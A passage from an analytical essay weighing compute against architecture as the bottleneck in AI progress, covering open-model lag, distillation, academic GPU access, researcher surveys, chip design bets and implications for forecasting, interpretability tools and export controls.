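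Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results deserve more weight.

To estimate how much computation such a lag is worth, suppose that effective compute at the frontier grows 10.7-fold a year, the rate Astral Codex Ten gives. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, so suppose that Moonshot faces a tenfold gap too.

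| Measure | Lag | Computation the lag is worth | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 1.8× | 5.5× |
| Epoch AI, average for 2026 | 4 months | 2.2× | 4.5× |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 months | 4.9 to 7.2× | 1.4 to 2.1× |

If the lag is only three months, something has made up for a 5.5-fold shortage of computation. It could be better architecture or distillation, the training of a model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI's essay tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the computation needed several-fold, which might account for the whole shortage.

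She points out that K3.1 Pro improved even though American companies had tightened their defences against distillation. This counts against the idea that Chinese progress is all copying. But Moonshot could have collected output earlier, and outsiders don't know how well the defences work.

The tenfold gap may also be an overestimate, since Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries or buy smuggled ones. And the lag could grow for reasons unrelated to chips or architecture. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed laboratories will gain an advantage by training on feedback from their users.

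Epoch AI's essay questions whether a shortage of chips makes laboratories more inventive than their richer rivals. The transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from companies with plenty of computing power. Those companies also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. The record of Chinese laboratories shows that careful design can keep a laboratory within months of the frontier, but it is much weaker evidence that architecture alone can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in hardware.

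### What can researchers find out with four GPUs?

Most academics have far less hardware than DeepSeek. In an April 2024 survey reported in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a typical academic could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 17% trained models of under a billion parameters from scratch. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) notes that 85% in the same survey had no budget for cloud computing.

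Four H100s running at 40% of their rated speed do about 10²¹ FLOPs in a week. That is enough to train a model with almost 3 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and about 24 times the computation that Barnett counted for the original transformer. An academic with this hardware could therefore invent the transformer's successor, but would need a million times more computation to test it at the size of the largest runs of 2026.

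Small experiments work best when the answer does not depend on scale. Researchers can calculate how much memory a design needs per token without training anything, and can check with little compute whether a faster method gives the same result as a slower one. They can also test what a given kind of layer can learn. In Merrill's variable-swapping task, the difference between two forms of linear attention was far too large to be noise. Small experiments also suit research on scarce text, because a shortage of text is the condition being studied.

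Small experiments are much worse at detecting a 20% saving, a benefit that grows with scale, or a router that fails only with hundreds of experts. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure how far many small trials could replace a large one. An academic can still measure a design at several sizes and report whether its advantage grows, so that a larger laboratory would know whether a bigger trial is worthwhile.

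Publicly funded computing could support that bigger trial. The pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. If architecture is the bottleneck, a few large comparisons that many teams design together might be more useful than hundreds of small allocations. Shifting resources this way would disappoint the many researchers whose work is unrelated to scaling.

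In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that papers from 2022 to 2024 that used more computing power had more citations. Well-funded groups are also better known, so computation may not be the cause. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title from 13,921 language-processing papers, but only 5,360 of them gave both the type and number of GPUs. Reported numbers can also be too low, since 65 of the 140 papers that Hao and colleagues could check had used more GPUs than they reported.

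### What researchers say they lack

In the best-known survey on this question, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) questioned more than 500 American AI researchers in 2022. CSET published the survey in 2023, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results. 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, and 52% gave large amounts of computation the same rating. If their budget doubled, 52% said they would hire people first, and about a fifth said they would buy computing power first.

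These answers do not establish what limits the largest transformers, because most respondents did not work on them, and people without much computing power tend to choose projects that don't need it. Those who used the most computing power were the most worried about getting enough. Even among all respondents, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked it. The survey also predates ChatGPT, whose success greatly increased competition for chips.

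Among the researchers, 59% strongly agreed that computation had driven the past decade's progress, but 40% expected it to drive the next decade's. The corresponding figures for better algorithms were 31% and 53%.

In a larger survey in 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much of each input. Researchers thought progress would have slowed most if the cost of computing had fallen less, and least if there had been less algorithmic progress or researcher effort. Their answers varied widely, and so many chose 0% or 100% that some may have misunderstood the question.

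An older survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), asked a question closer to the trillionfold thought experiment. In it, 51.2% of experts thought that unlimited computation would make AI progress at least twice as fast. None of these surveys asked about the transformer's architecture separately from other algorithms, so they can't show whether researchers would rather improve hardware or architecture.

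### Should designers build chips for today's transformer?

A chip designer has to guess the answer years in advance. Suppose a specialised chip runs today's transformers k times as fast as a flexible chip, but runs other designs at only a fifth of the flexible chip's speed. If p is the probability that transformers remain the main workload, the specialised chip is the better bet on average when

p × k + (1 − p) × 0.2 > 1

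With a threefold speedup, p has to exceed only 29%, compared with 73% for a speedup of 1.3. The numbers are invented, but they show why a designer might reasonably bet on transformers even while expecting something to replace them.

Attention in transformers has also changed since 2017. Kimi K3 uses linear attention in most of its layers, and DeepSeek-V4 compresses its attention in two different ways. A circuit built around the original design would suit only part of either model. Both still depend on multiplying large matrices and reading a lot of memory, so hardware that speeds up these operations is a safer investment.

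Chips can be specialised in some ways without losing much flexibility. DeepSeek's V4 stores most of its parameters in 4 bits and multiplies them by 8-bit numbers. Existing chips do this no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, but DeepSeek calculates that future chips could do it a third more efficiently. Adding this feature carries little risk if the architecture changes, because a new network would probably use low-precision multiplication too.

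### Forecasting, safety research and policy

Forecasters can project progress from spending, factories and chip designs if computation is the bottleneck, because these change fairly gradually. An architectural bottleneck would make progress depend on discoveries whose dates nobody can predict. By Ho's estimate, the transformer alone contributed as much as nearly two years of average algorithmic progress, so one idea could easily make a forecast wrong by that much. Past trends already include past discoveries, so extrapolating them works well if progress consists of many small improvements, but less well if one change provided most of it, as Gundlach's experiments suggest.

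The answer affects how long safety researchers' tools will stay useful. Many of these researchers study what happens inside a transformer, such as which earlier tokens the model attends to or what information the residual stream carries. If transformers persist, researchers can build on this knowledge for years. A new architecture could make some of it useless just as models become more capable.

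However, a model can still be called a transformer after its parts change. Most of Kimi K3's layers use linear attention, which does not keep a separate entry for each earlier token, so tools that examine those entries can't be used on these layers. Tools built for a single residual stream are also harder to apply to designs with several. Methods that need only a layer's outputs should transfer more easily. Looped models raise a different problem because they can do more of their reasoning internally, where people can't read it as text. Safety researchers could prepare by testing their tools on hybrids and looped models now, while small open versions are available.

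Limits on chips are more effective if computation is the bottleneck. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* compares computing power to oil and steel because it is scarce, concentrated and controllable. The usual objection is that better methods keep reducing the hardware needed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. If efficiency kept tripling every year, about 40 would be enough by 2027, and inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips.

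That objection is weaker if many gains appear only at large scale. In Gundlach's account, a decade of better algorithms helped small training runs far less than large ones, so someone with 40 chips would not get the full benefit. Limits can also preserve a lead even if they only delay others in reaching a given ability. DeepSeek's complaints suggest that export controls hurt, but its models show that the controls have not stopped progress. CSET concluded from its survey that restricting computation would affect some kinds of AI research much more than others.

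A sudden architectural gain would create a different problem for policy. A design ten times as efficient would have the same effect for OpenAI as 20 months of growth in computing power at its recent rate. A limit on new chips could not prevent such a jump, because the company could run the design on hardware it already has. The more chips companies install while they wait for better ideas, the larger the jump could be.

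Even a great discovery would take time to apply. Epoch AI's essay assumes about three months for a new training run, after researchers have worked out how to make the method succeed. Engineers might also need to rewrite software for layers that are poorly suited to existing chips. A large saving in one resource also does not always carry over to the others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of its predecessor's at a million tokens, so the same memory could hold ten times as many conversations. But the arithmetic per token fell only 3.7-fold, so a company already limited by its chips' arithmetic capacity could generate at most 3.7 times as many tokens.
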